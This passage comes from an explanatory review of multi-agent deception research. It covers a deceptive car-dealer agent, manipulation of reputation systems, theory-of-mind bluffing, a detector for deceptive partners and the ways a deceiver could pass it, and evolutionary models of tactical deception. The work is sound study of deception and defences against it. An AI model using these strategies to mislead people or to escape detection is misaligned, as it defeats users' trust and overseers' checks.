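Sarkadi and colleagues call θ a conditional probability, but they calculate it by multiplying its parts as if they were independent. Poor skill or low confidence in the model therefore always lowers the dealer's estimate of the buyer's trust, whereas a person who is bad at reading others may just as easily overestimate it. In every case they worked through, the buyer has the rule that the dealer attributes to him, so a deception never fails because the dealer has misunderstood the buyer's reasoning.

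θ is better understood as a measure of the dealer's willingness to risk a lie than as the chance that the lie will work. The buyer's response is not random in the model, because he believes the dealer if α reaches his threshold and disbelieves it otherwise.

### Intended and successful deception

A deception is intended, in this model, if the dealer chooses its answer because it expects the answer to produce the false belief. It is successful if the buyer ends up with that belief. Either can occur without the other. Sarkadi and colleagues demonstrate this with α = 0.4, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.8, which give θ = 0.256. They work through the case of a cautious dealer and a sceptical buyer, and the same numbers produce all four combinations if only the profiles change:

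| | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless dealer | Lies, and the buyer believes it: intended and successful | Lies, and the buyer believes the opposite: intended but unsuccessful |
| Cautious dealer | Tells the truth, and the buyer believes it: neither intended nor successful | Tells the truth, and the buyer believes the opposite: successful but not intended |

The sceptical buyer infers the truth when the dealer lies to him and a falsehood when the dealer is honest. Sarkadi and colleagues call the second outcome "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. They conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic and help the deceiver, who gets what it wanted without any drawbacks deception might have. The same thing happens to a credulous buyer if his trust is below 0.25.

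This result depends on how the model handles distrust. The buyer first accepts the dealer's answer, then checks whether he trusts the dealer, and if he doesn't, he adopts the opposite belief. A real buyer who distrusts a dealer would often remain undecided or take the car to a mechanic. If the simulated buyer suspended judgement instead, he would not conclude that the BMW was safe, and the unintended deception would disappear. The rule also works only for questions with two possible answers. If he had asked which of ten cars was the safest, he could not have worked out which one to choose by disbelieving the dealer. The finding therefore shows a risk of treating distrusted sources as reliably wrong, but is little evidence about scepticism in general.

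It is also doubtful whether the outcome is deception. The dealer still wants the buyer to hold the false belief but has decided not to try to make him believe it, so the outcome does not meet the functional definition. However, a dealer that foresaw the buyer's distrust could tell the truth to mislead him. That would meet the definition, but the dealer would have to model the buyer's opinion of its honesty, and Sarkadi and colleagues left this deeper order of theory of mind out of the program.

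Because β and γ are at most 1, θ can never exceed α, the buyer's trust. A cautious dealer lies only when θ is at least 0.75, so the buyer's trust is also at least 0.75, which is enough for even a sceptical buyer to believe the lie. In the model, a cautious dealer's lies therefore always succeed, and only a reckless dealer facing a sceptical buyer can lie and fail. This follows from the assumption that nobody ever overestimates trust.

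Sarkadi and colleagues evaluated the model by working out the result for each pair of profiles over the possible ranges of α and θ, and they used the car sale to show how the Jason implementation works. They showed that a programmer can turn the psychological ideas into a working agent, and they worked out what the rules imply. They did not measure how often such a dealer would deceive a person. No human buyers took part, and the researchers chose the values of trust, skill and confidence themselves, leaving how to compute them to other work. They present the ability to analyse the deceiver without user studies as an advantage. By contrast, they report that Clark successfully tested his 2010 "lying machine", a program that exploits known fallacies in people's reasoning, through psychological studies of users.

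### What the buyer does not know to ask

The buyer asks about safety because he is aware that he doesn't know whether the car is safe. Sarkadi and colleagues call this a known unknown. They include it mainly to explain why he asks, since the dealer could also volunteer a fact that had never occurred to the buyer. They are stricter about the conclusion the dealer wants him to reach, which must be an unknown unknown, a belief he is not yet aware of.

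This helps a deceiver, because the buyer may check the answer he asked for but not what he infers from it. Suppose he asks the seller in the earlier example whether the car passed its inspection. He could confirm that the certificate is genuine and still draw the wrong conclusion about the brakes.

The term fits the BMW example less well, since anyone who visits a car dealer has presumably thought about buying a car. In practice the condition means that the buyer has not already concluded that he should buy the BMW. The researchers include it because the dealer could not have caused him to believe something he already believed. The model therefore excludes sustaining an existing false belief, which Chisholm and Feehan counted as deception. It also excludes replacing a true belief with a false one, because the buyer would then need a way to choose between what he believed and what he had just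 heard.

The dealer's procedure can produce half-truths as well as lies. It checks what the buyer will conclude from an answer, and Sarkadi and colleagues point out that the dealer need not believe that a misleading answer is false. "It passed" would be such an answer for the car with the worn brakes.

In such a case the dealer's caution has no effect in the Jason version. If its estimate of success is high enough, the dealer says that the car passed in order to mislead, and if the estimate is too low, it gives the same answer because it falls back on the truth. In the researchers' pseudocode, a separate sketch of the procedure, the dealer falls back instead on an answer that would not lead to the target belief. A dealer whose estimate was too low to try the half-truth would therefore lie and say that the car had failed. The two versions agree in the BMW example only because the misleading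 answer there is a lie.

### Trading arguments

The BMW buyer asks one question and accepts or rejects the answer. A more determined buyer would object, and the dealer would have to defend its story. Researchers in computational argumentation model such exchanges as games in which two players attack each other's arguments. *Deceptive Storytelling in Artificial Dialogue Games* (Sarkadi, McBurney and Parsons, 2019) applies this approach to deception, and the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) includes a paper by Sarkadi on the same subject.

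Most work in this field begins with Dung's abstract argumentation, which he published in 1995. It represents a debate as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members attack each other and together they attack every argument that attacks any of them. Consider three claims about the car:

- a: The brakes are sound, because the car passed its inspection.
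- b: A garage bill from May lists worn brakes. (This attacks a.)
- c: That bill is for a different car. (This attacks b.)

When a and b are the only arguments, b defeats a because nothing attacks b. Once the seller adds c, the set {a, c} is admissible because its members don't conflict and c attacks b, the only argument against a. The buyer can no longer defend b unless he finds an argument that attacks c.

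The seller may have invented c. The calculation uses only the arguments the players have put forward, so a false argument counts as much as a true one until somebody attacks it. In this kind of game, a deceiver therefore needs to predict which arguments the interrogator can produce. The best lie is one the interrogator cannot attack, such as a claim about a garage that has since closed and left no records.

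Castagna's own paper in the handbook describes a move useful to an interrogator. A player may suppose that something the opponent said is true, without accepting it, and show that this leads to a problem. In his example, each new claim a Mr Corleone makes to rescue his story gives a prosecutor something else to check. The prosecutor asks about a transfer of some 20 million dollars, and Corleone replies that he inherited it from his aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor supposes this is true and points out that, according to the records, Mary Corleone died three years ago. Corleone says he meant another relative, Mary Rossi. The prosecutor supposes this too, and objects that there is no official record of her.

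The rules for supposing favour whoever is challenging a claim. The challenger may combine premises from all the arguments the defender has used to support it, but the defender may borrow premises only from the objection it is answering. Each claim a seller invents to defend the brakes therefore gives the buyer more material for finding a contradiction. Similarly, a human liar can find a story harder to maintain as it gets longer, although the game does not measure cognitive load.

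Castagna designed his game to represent how one agent tests information in its own mind, and he leaves extending it to dialogues between agents for later work. If the player defending an argument wins, he treats the information in it as reliable by the game's standard. That may be reasonable when an agent argues with itself in good faith, but a deceiver's win shows only that the interrogator has run out of objections. For example, Mr Corleone's second story would have survived if the prosecutor had been unable to consult the records.

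## How do agents decide whom to trust when some of them deceive?

An interrogator who cannot check a story has to decide whether to trust the person telling it. The buyer of the BMW was in this position, and Sarkadi and colleagues assigned him a level of trust in the dealer. In practice, a buyer has to estimate this himself from what he knows about the dealer, their past dealings and other people's reports, and a deceiver can interfere with all three.

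### Trust as a belief and a bet

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed a socio-cognitive theory that explains trust by what an agent believes and wants. A buyer who wants a mechanic to inspect a car's brakes trusts her if he believes she is able to find a fault and willing to tell him about it. He may then decide to rely on her, by hiring her and not checking the brakes himself. In *Principles of trust for MAS*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) describe trust as a bet, because relying on another agent is risky. They calculate a degree of trust from the agent's beliefs, and the agent uses it to decide whether to delegate a task.

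Some invented figures show how such a decision could work. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that the mechanic would find a fault, and an 80% chance that she would report one she found. The chance that she does what he needs is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a reliable inspection is worth $500 to him and an unreliable one would cost him $1,000, the expected value of hiring her is

0.72 × 500 − 0.28 × 1,000 = $80,

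so the bet is worth taking. If an unreliable inspection would cost him $2,000, he should not hire her, although his opinion of her is the same.

A deceiver can misrepresent either ability or willingness, so it helps to keep the two apart. A mechanic with a forged diploma misleads a buyer about her ability. If she is skilled but secretly takes a commission from the dealer, she misleads the buyer about her willingness, and a test of skill would not expose her. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, apply this distinction to assistants built on language models. Such an assistant can sound confident and warm whether or not it is competent, so they suggest tying its statements of confidence to evidence from the particular task. They want users to rely on the assistant appropriately, not to accept as much as possible.

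Castelfranchi and Falcone start from trust in objects and tools, which does not depend on willingness, and work up to social trust, which depends on morality and reputation. They later extended the account to the emotional side of trust in their book *Trust Theory* (2010). A program that bargains for its owner is hard to place on this scale. Castelfranchi asked whether people would develop real social trust in such machines, and whether that would be morally acceptable.

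### The layers of trust

Someone who buys a car online relies on more than the seller. According to Sarkadi, Castelfranchi and Tan distinguished trust in one's own agent and in mediating agents, in the environment and infrastructure, in potential partners, and in authorities. Deception can enter at every layer:

| Layer | Example | A possible deception |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent | A program that searches and bids for the buyer | It hides cheaper cars because its maker earns a commission on dearer ones |
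| Mediating agent | A comparison service | It presents the sellers who pay it most as the best offers |
| Infrastructure | The marketplace's messages and payment pages | A thief sets up a copy of the payment page |
| Partner | The seller | She says that worn brakes are sound |
| Authority | The inspector who certifies cars | He takes a bribe and certifies an unsafe one |

The layers depend on one another. An inspection certificate reduces the buyer's need to trust the seller, but only if he trusts the inspector and the website that displays the certificate. His own agent matters most, since he may see the other layers only through it. Castelfranchi complained that companies were developing electronic commerce mainly from the sellers' point of view, and hoped that agents would help consumers, who know less about the goods. But an agent whose maker earns money from sellers could favour the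 sellers instead.

### Turning experience into a score

The socio-cognitive theory explains what trust consists of, but a program also needs a way to update it after each transaction. A common method comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If an agent has had r good and s bad experiences with a partner, the partner's expected reliability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

With no experience, the formula gives 1/2, a lower starting point than the presumption of honesty in Levine's truth-default theory. One good experience raises the score only to 2/3, because a single success is weak evidence. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of reliability is, given r and s. The formula gives the average of that curve when every level was equally likely at the start.

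The average score does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. A stranger scores 0.5, and so does a partner with whom the agent has had 50 good and 50 bad experiences, so an agent that looks only at the score cannot tell them apart. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the plausible values spread, is about 0.29 for the stranger and 0.05 for the familiar partner.

Most agents have too little experience of their own, so they ask others, who may lie. Suppose the buyer is choosing between two garages to inspect the BMW. He has had four good experiences and two bad ones with garage A, and one of each with garage B. Their scores are

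A: (4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.625

B: (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5,

so he prefers A. Three friends of B's owner then falsely report one good experience each. If the buyer counts these as his own, B's score rises to (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.71 and he switches to B.

He can protect himself by keeping a record of the witnesses as well. TRAVOS, a trust model for agents that form virtual organisations, compares a witness's earlier opinions with what then happened, and gives less weight to opinions from inaccurate witnesses. Its statistics are more elaborate, but the same beta formula can illustrate the idea. If each of the three witnesses has already misled the buyer three times and never been right, each has a reliability of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. Their three reports then count as 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of a good experience, and B's score is

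(1 + 0.6 + 1) / (2 + 0.6 + 2) = 0.57.

The buyer goes back to A, but only after learning from nine false reports. If the witnesses were strangers, each with a reliability of 0.5, B would score 0.64 and still win.

Asking more witnesses can help when liars are a minority. *Robustness of reputation based trust boolean case* describes a mechanism that uses the expected percentage of liars to calculate how many witnesses an agent should ask to find a good provider with a chosen probability. In the experiments, performance declined gradually as the share of liars grew. Suppose that 20% of witnesses lie, the rest know the right answer, and a buyer follows the majority. The buyer gets the right answer 80% of the time by asking one witness and 94% of the time by asking five independent ones. If half of all witnesses lie, asking more of them doesn't help, and if most lie, it makes the buyer more likely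 to be wrong. Witnesses may also not be independent, as when three of them are friends of the same garage owner, and counting them separately then overstates the evidence.

### Attacks on reputation, and who pays for the defences

Reputation systems have to serve honest sellers as well as buyers. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) says one purpose of these systems is to let serious providers represent their reliability correctly. Defences against manipulation can make this harder, because an honest newcomer looks the same as a deceiver with a new account.

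A marketplace can make false praise, like that from garage B's friends, more expensive by accepting reviews only after a confirmed purchase. It can also give less weight to reviewers without a record, but a new seller's first customers may well be new themselves. If their reviews count half, the seller needs four satisfied customers instead of two to reach a score of 0.75.

Slander also hurts newcomers most. Three false complaints lower an established seller's score from 0.99 to 0.96 if the seller has 98 good reviews and no bad ones, while a newcomer with two good reviews falls from 0.75 to 0.43. The usual defence is to ignore reports that differ sharply from the rest. This protects the established seller, since three complaints stand out against 98 good reviews. But the newcomer has more slanderers than honest reviewers, so the same filter could throw out the two honest reviews. It could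 also hide true complaints about an established seller who cheats only now and then.

A seller with a bad record can escape it by opening a new account. If buyers have had two good and six bad experiences with him, his score is 0.3, and a new account raises it to 0.5. The marketplace can reduce this incentive by starting everyone lower. If it adds three imaginary bad experiences to every account, the formula becomes (r + 1) / (r + s + 5). The seller's old account then scores 0.23 and a new one 0.2, so he gains nothing by starting again, although a seller with a much worse record still would. An honest newcomer now needs three good transactions to reach the old starting score of 0.5, and has to find customers willing to deal with someone who scores 0.2. Identity checks and deposits avoid low starting scores, but they require newcomers to give up some privacy or money.

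Some deceivers earn a good reputation honestly to exploit it later. After twenty small, honest sales, a seller's score is 21/22, or 0.95. If he then sells one car with a hidden fault, it falls only to 21/23, or 0.91. The beta formula treats reliability as fixed, so a planned betrayal has the same effect as an isolated accident. One remedy is to give older experiences less weight. If every new sale reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, the seller's score is 0.86 before the fraud and 0.71 after it. But then no seller can score above 0.86, and an honest seller's score falls further after a single mishap.

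The marketplace could also give large sales more weight, but this would slow down newcomers who start with cheap goods. Neither remedy prevents the first betrayal, because the score changes only afterwards. Holding the payment until the buyer has had the car checked could prevent it. Honest sellers would then have to wait for their money, which would be hardest for newcomers with little in reserve.

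### Consultants who profit from ignorance

A reputation system can fail even when nobody files a false report. Staab and Caminada, in *On the Profitability of Incompetence*, simulated a market in which consultants sell advice that clients cannot check, so clients can judge only how well informed a consultant is. Their examples include climate forecasts and a pension fund's long-term investment strategy, where the outcome may not be known until the end of an expert's career.

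Staab and Caminada define being informed as having an argument one can defend against criticism. In the dispute about the brakes, someone who knows of the garage bill is better informed than someone who knows only that the car passed its inspection. This holds even if the bill is for a different car and the worse-informed person happens to be right.

The simulation uses a chain of such arguments, each defeating the one before it. New arguments become available every round, and each costs a consultant the same amount. Well-informed consultants buy them all immediately. Ill-informed consultants buy two more only when they meet a client who knows at least as much as they do. In a successful consultation, the client learns one or two arguments. The client pays only if the consultant knew more, and otherwise looks for another consultant.

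Clients choose consultants by price and reputation. The attractiveness of consultant i is

a_i = w × c_i + (1 − w) × r_i,

where c_i is the consultant's cheapness, r_i is its reputation, and w is the importance of price to the clients. Staab and Caminada calculate reputation with the beta formula and then scale it so that the best consultant has a reputation of 1. An experience is good if the consultant knew more than the client. Whether the advice was right has no effect on the score.

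The simulations used 128 consultants and 1,024 clients, with 1,024 runs per setting. When two new arguments appeared per round and the profit margin was 10%, ill-informed consultants lost money over part of the range of w. Clients often found that these consultants knew no more than they did, refused to pay and gave them a bad reputation. These consultants also charged not much less than well-informed ones. With eight new arguments per round, the result reversed. In a market where only a tenth of the consultants were ill-informed, being well informed was generally unprofitable, whether clients cared about price or reputation. Being ill-informed also tended to be more profitable when clients preferred cheap advice and when more of the consultants were ill-informed, with exceptions when knowledge changed slowly.

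The reversal occurs because a well-informed consultant has higher costs. At the fastest rate, it buys eight arguments per round, while a client learns at most two. It has to charge more, so it attracts fewer clients and must recover its costs from those who remain, but the model caps its fee at the price of one argument. An ill-informed consultant only has to stay slightly ahead of its clients.

The result therefore depends on clients being unable to check the advice and on knowledge changing faster than they can learn it. Staab and Caminada assumed that all clients report honestly and share every experience, which makes it harder for ill-informed consultants to survive. Better reporting would not solve the problem, because clients already report honestly that the consultant knew more than they did. Staab and Caminada suggest that clients could review old advice and lower the reputation of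 consultants whose advice conflicts with the clients' current beliefs. This would punish good consultants whenever those beliefs are wrong.

They compare their result with the behaviour of credit rating agencies, which regulators and the public kept using after the financial crisis exposed their poor performance. As they acknowledge, there are few rating agencies and many simulated consultants, so the comparison is only suggestive. The model also leaves out bankruptcy, and its clients never change their preferences.

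Sarkadi describes the ill-informed consultants as agents that bullshit their way through society to seem competent. The agents have no beliefs about their own ignorance, so this is an interpretation of their strategy. In terms of the socio-cognitive theory, they mislead clients about their ability, not their willingness.

### Belief, score and general trust

The meaning of deception depends on how a model represents trust. For example, a mechanic might accept a commission from a car dealer and pass cars with worn brakes. If trust is a belief about a partner, she deceives a buyer as soon as she makes him believe that she will report faults honestly, even if his own car turns out to be fine. Representing trust this way lets a modeller show why the buyer trusts her and which new fact would change his mind, but the modeller has to program every agent's beliefs.

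If trust is a score, deception is anything that makes the score a poor predictor of the mechanic's behaviour. The buyer may drive for a year without noticing a problem with the brakes and record a good experience, so deception raises the mechanic's score unless it is discovered, in which case it lowers it. The score also combines ability and willingness. A clumsy mechanic and a corrupt one can both score 0.7, but a second opinion from the same dealer's network would help only against clumsiness.

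Agents can also place the same trust in every member of a population. If buyers know only that 90 of 100 mechanics are honest, they trust each mechanic at 0.9, including the ten who are dishonest. A mechanic who deceives them exploits trust that the honest mechanics earned. If a scandal lowers the buyers' estimate to 70 in 100, the honest mechanics lose as much trust as the corrupt ones. Such a model can represent this loss of confidence across a large group with very little computation, but its buyers cannot single out a particular mechanic to avoid.

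## Does reasoning about other minds protect agents from deception?

A trust score is based on a partner's past behaviour, so it cannot protect an agent from a first betrayal. An agent with theory of mind can also consider what its partner wants it to believe now. How much this helps depends on how many steps of such reasoning each side can manage.

### A bluff and its answer

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated a small game in which one player can bluff. The row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right. They play either game A or game B, chosen at random beforehand, and the column player never learns which. The table gives the row player's points, and the column player loses whatever the row player gains.

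| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose for now that the row player knows which game it is. If it gives no thought to the other player's reasoning, it treats the three columns as equally likely. In game A, top then earns (4 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 2 on average and bottom only 0.67, so it plays top. In game B it plays bottom for the same reason. Players who reason about each other can exploit this habit:

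- A column player of order zero knows the habit. When it sees top, it concludes that this is game A and chooses middle, so neither side gains.
- A row player of order one predicts that conclusion. In game A it plays bottom, the column player takes this for game B and chooses left, and the row player earns 4.
- A column player of order two expects the bluff. It sees bottom, concludes that this is game A and chooses right, which costs the row player 2.

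The players in the simulation play 12 rounds and learn their points only at the end, so the victim cannot notice its losses as they happen. The order-one bluff produced an average gap of 7 points between the players, compared with the 8 points that a bluff would produce if it worked in every round.

The order-two player is safe from this bluff, but it can mistake honest play for a bluff. Alon and colleagues' agents assume that an opponent reasons exactly one order below them, so if the order-two player meets a row player who honestly plays top in game A, it suspects a bluff, concludes that this is game B and chooses right. It loses 2 points, while the order-zero player would have lost nothing. *Between prudence and paranoia* describes the same problem in simulations of another game. Deep reasoning supported reasonable scepticism when it was suited to the opponent, but agents that reasoned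 too deeply became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

### What each further order is worth

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, measured how much each order of theory of mind helps agents in a game called Colored Trails. Their agents avoid the mistake described above because they can treat a partner as reasoning at any order below their own, and they adjust to what they observe. Their order-zero agents are also simpler than Alon and colleagues', since they attribute no goals to anyone and just learn which offers succeed.

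Three players stand on a board of coloured tiles and need a chip of the right colour for each step. A player earns 50 points for reaching its goal or loses 10 for every tile it falls short, and each unused chip is worth 5. Two players simultaneously offer to swap chips with the third, who accepts the better offer or neither. The researchers ran 1,001 games in a row, repeated this 5,000 times, and recorded how much negotiation added to each player's score in the final game.

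When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, reasoning about others helped little. Against an order-zero rival, an order-zero agent gained about 15 points and an order-one agent 16.8, and higher orders added nothing. When all three changed with each game, the order-zero agent could no longer learn from experience and gained nothing, while an order-one agent facing it gained 22 points. Orders two and three brought further, smaller advantages against rivals that also used theory of mind. Order four brought no significant advantage in any setting.

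Much of the benefit went to the player who received the offers. In the unchanging game, that player's gain from negotiation rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points when both rivals reasoned at order two instead of order zero, because they outbid each other. Each rival's gain fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4 points.

The same group had already compared orders of theory of mind in four competitive games, in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013). A later negotiation study, *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), found diminishing returns above order two and reported that this agreed with results from more abstract settings. People also seem to use few steps of reasoning, as De Weerd and colleagues cite one estimate that players in experimental games average 1.5 steps and another nearer 0.5.

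These negotiation results are more about predicting other agents than about protecting against deception. In the 2022 game, everyone can see all the chips and goals, and an accepted offer takes effect immediately, so players have nothing to lie about. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) comes closer to modelling deception. In its model, buyers act so as to reveal less about what they want, and suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret or ignore their signals. A seller who ignores the signals avoids being misled but also loses the information in honest ones.

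### Uncertainty about the world and the other mind

Alon and colleagues build their agents on the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the true state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state, revises these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

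The interactive version adds the other agent to the things the first is uncertain about. It describes the other agent by a type θ, which combines fixed traits, such as what the agent wants, with its current beliefs. If s is the state of the world, the agent assigns probabilities to pairs (s, θ). When it sees the other agent take action a, it revises them by Bayes' rule:

P(s, θ | a) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × P(s, θ).

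A pair becomes more probable if it made the observed action likely. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives a fuller formula that also includes how the world and the other agent's beliefs change after each move.

In the simulated bluffing game, the row player knows which game it is only half the time. The column player therefore starts with four equally likely possibilities, since the game can be A or B and the opponent can be informed or uninformed. An informed opponent almost always plays top in A and bottom in B, and an uninformed one plays each half the time. After seeing top once, the column player assigns a probability of 50% to "game A, informed", almost nothing to "game B, informed", and 25% to each uninformed case. The total probability of game A is then 75%, and it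 rises to 83% if the column player sees top a second time.

The agent also uses its model to plan. The software car dealer simulated what a buyer would conclude from one answer. An agent of order one can do this over a series of moves, accepting a loss now if the belief it creates in the other agent will let it gain more later.

### Why a shallower agent misses the bluff

The column player considers four possibilities, but none of them is a row player who plays bottom in game A to mislead it. Bayes' rule only moves probability among those four, so the column player wrongly attributes every bluffing move to one of them. After seeing bottom twice, it is 83% sure of the wrong game, and each further play of bottom makes it surer.

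To add the missing possibility, the victim would have to model an agent that is modelling the victim's current beliefs. Those beliefs would now include the new possibility, so the model would have to contain itself. The hierarchy avoids this circularity by letting each agent model only agents of lower orders. Alon and colleagues conclude that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones unless they have some other defence.

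This is a limit on agents built in this way. A person can suspect a lie without being able to reconstruct the liar's reasoning, and Alon and colleagues cite a model by Oey and others whose agents know that they may be lied to. Alon and colleagues also define deception as requiring the deceiver to reason more deeply than the victim, so by their definition two agents that reason equally deeply cannot deceive each other. Under the functional definition they can. The seller with the worn brakes doesn't need to reason more deeply than her buyer to deceive him, because she knows something about the car that he does not.

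### Noticing that something is wrong

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that lets a victim recognise that its list of possible opponents must be incomplete. They tested it mainly in an ultimatum game repeated over 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

The order-zero receiver thinks the sender is either selfish or random. A selfish sender starts low and raises its offers after refusals, so the receiver refuses until the offers are good enough. Refusals have no effect on a random sender, so the best policy with one is to accept everything. An order-one sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which a selfish sender would rarely make. Once the receiver believes the offers are random, the sender cuts them sharply. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending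 on the share it needed to make a profit.

With the defence, the receiver tests the sender after every round against each type on its list. It simulates 200 series of offers from that type, together with the rewards they would have brought. The type passes if

q_δ ≤ c ≤ q_(1−δ) and q_ω ≤ R ≤ q_(1−ω).

Here c measures how much gzip, a standard compression program, can shrink the series of observed offers, and R is the receiver's total reward so far. The bounds come from the simulations. With ω = 0.1, for example, the reward must lie within the middle 80% of simulated rewards, and with ω = 0.3 within the middle 40%. δ sets the bounds for compression in the same way. A deceiver that repeats the same low offer fails the compression test because repetitive data compress too well, and one that pays too little fails the reward test.

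If a type fails either test, the receiver removes it from the list permanently. When no type is left, the receiver refuses every further offer. These refusals cost both players money, but an order-one sender can predict them and has a reason to avoid causing them. In the simulations, the senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more. At δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

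The receiver can end up worse off even when the gap shrinks. Without the defence, it earned about 0.1 per round. Against a sender that profited from keeping anything over a tenth of the money, most settings of the defence raised this, and the best doubled it. Against a sender that profited only from keeping more than half, the receiver usually earned less than 0.1, because the refusals began early and left both sides with almost nothing. Only the most lenient setting tested (0.1 for both δ and ω) raised the receiver's reward.

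Alon and colleagues also gave the defence to the order-one bluffer in the row and column game, which an order-two opponent had been exploiting. The rewards were hidden, so the bluffer could check only whether the opponent's moves had roughly the expected frequencies. When they did not, it switched to the row with the better worst case. In game A this is top, which can never lose points, while bottom can lose 2. Top is also the honest move, so the defence protected the bluffer by making it stop deceiving. The opponent adapted, and both players ended up with zero.

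### The cost of false alarms

Some senders in the ultimatum game really are random, and the defence often mistakes them for deceivers, partly because of the rule it uses. If the receiver accepts only the middle 80% of simulated rewards, a random sender has about a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range in any given round. The receiver repeats this test every round, applies a second test as well, and treats any failure as permanent.

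The chance of a false alarm was nearly one half even at the most lenient setting, and almost 1 at strict settings. The receiver's average reward from a random sender fell from an expected 0.5 per round to about 0.4 at the most lenient setting, and fell further as the tests became stricter. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive" and found no setting that was best against every kind of sender.

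Other harmless surprises can trigger the rule. An unexpectedly generous partner fails the reward test because the receiver is earning too much, and a partner who makes mistakes may fail the pattern test. The rule detects behaviour that doesn't fit expectations, and deception is only one cause of that. It can also miss a deceiver who imitates a random sender well enough, although the imitation limits what the deceiver can take.

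### An arms race

If a victim can defend itself by reasoning one step further, a deceiver can respond by doing the same. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) studies this in a population of deceivers and investigators with different orders of theory of mind. In its Evolutionary Deception Game, investigators had to reason one order higher than deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle of dominance. Social learning and population size also influenced which strategies dominated.

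This requirement puts the burden on defenders, who must reason more deeply than deceivers. Real agents will not necessarily keep adding orders of reasoning, though. Orders beyond the third brought no further benefit in the negotiation simulations. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) modelled the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Natural selection favoured strategies with limited reasoning, provided that agents could make reasoning mistakes and were tempted to continue by higher gains. Populations may therefore settle at a modest depth of reasoning, where a deceiver who can reason one step further still has an advantage.

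### Deceivers who will pay to do harm

Refusing every offer deters a sender only if the sender minds losing the money. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) go further in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, stating that agents can mitigate deception from deeper reasoners only if everyone cares solely about their own payoff. They add that deceivers who will accept a loss to deceive someone are probably impossible to deter.

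They cite the arms race paper as showing this, but that paper appeared in 2023, before the first version of Alon and colleagues' defence, so it cannot have tested that defence. The closest result they mention is that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents want to do better than others, which they credit to *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024). Alon and colleagues did not test the claim either, but assumed that an agent deceives only if this brings at least as much reward as any other policy. The claim is therefore an inference from separate results.

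A simple calculation supports this for the ultimatum game. Suppose a sender can split the money equally for 12 rounds, earning 6 units, or keep 0.9 units per round until the receiver starts refusing. If the receiver starts refusing after six rounds, deceiving earns the sender 5.4 units, so a sender that cares only about its own reward should share. But a sender that wants to finish ahead should deceive, because sharing gives it no lead and deceiving gives it a lead of 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8 units. The threat of refusal doesn't deter this sender, even though deceiving leaves it 0.6 units worse off than sharing and leaves the receiver 5.4 units worse off.

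In the row and column game, the claim is wrong. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the row player's lead is always twice its own score, and a player who wants a bigger lead makes the same choices as one who wants a higher score. The defence also works differently in that game. The defender doesn't need to deter anyone, because choosing the row with the better worst case limits its losses whatever the opponent wants.

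## When does deception destroy cooperation in a population?

An agent can limit its losses to a deceiver by refusing the deceiver's offers. In a larger group, other agents may see the deceiver prosper and copy it, which can harm agents the deceiver never met. Whether cooperation survives depends on how much deceivers earn as they become more common.

### Why cooperation attracts deceivers

Many models explain how cooperation evolves using conditional cooperators, which help only partners who also help. McNally and Jackson (2013) write in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that almost all of these models assume that cheats make no effort to hide. Their model adds cheats that try to hide their cheating.

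Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which helping costs the helper c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Besides conditional cooperators, there are open defectors, who never help, and tactical deceivers, who never help either but pay d to conceal it. Cooperators sometimes make mistakes and help an open defector, in a share s of their encounters. A deceiver's disguise works with probability q, and when it fails, the deceiver may still profit from an ordinary mistake. It therefore receives help in a share e = q + s − qs of its encounters with cooperators. If x_C, x_T and x_H are the shares of cooperators, tactical deceivers and open defectors in the population, their average payoffs per round are:

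- Conditional cooperator: (b − c)x_C − c·e·x_T − c·s·x_H
- Tactical deceiver: b·e·x_C − d
- Open defector: b·s·x_C

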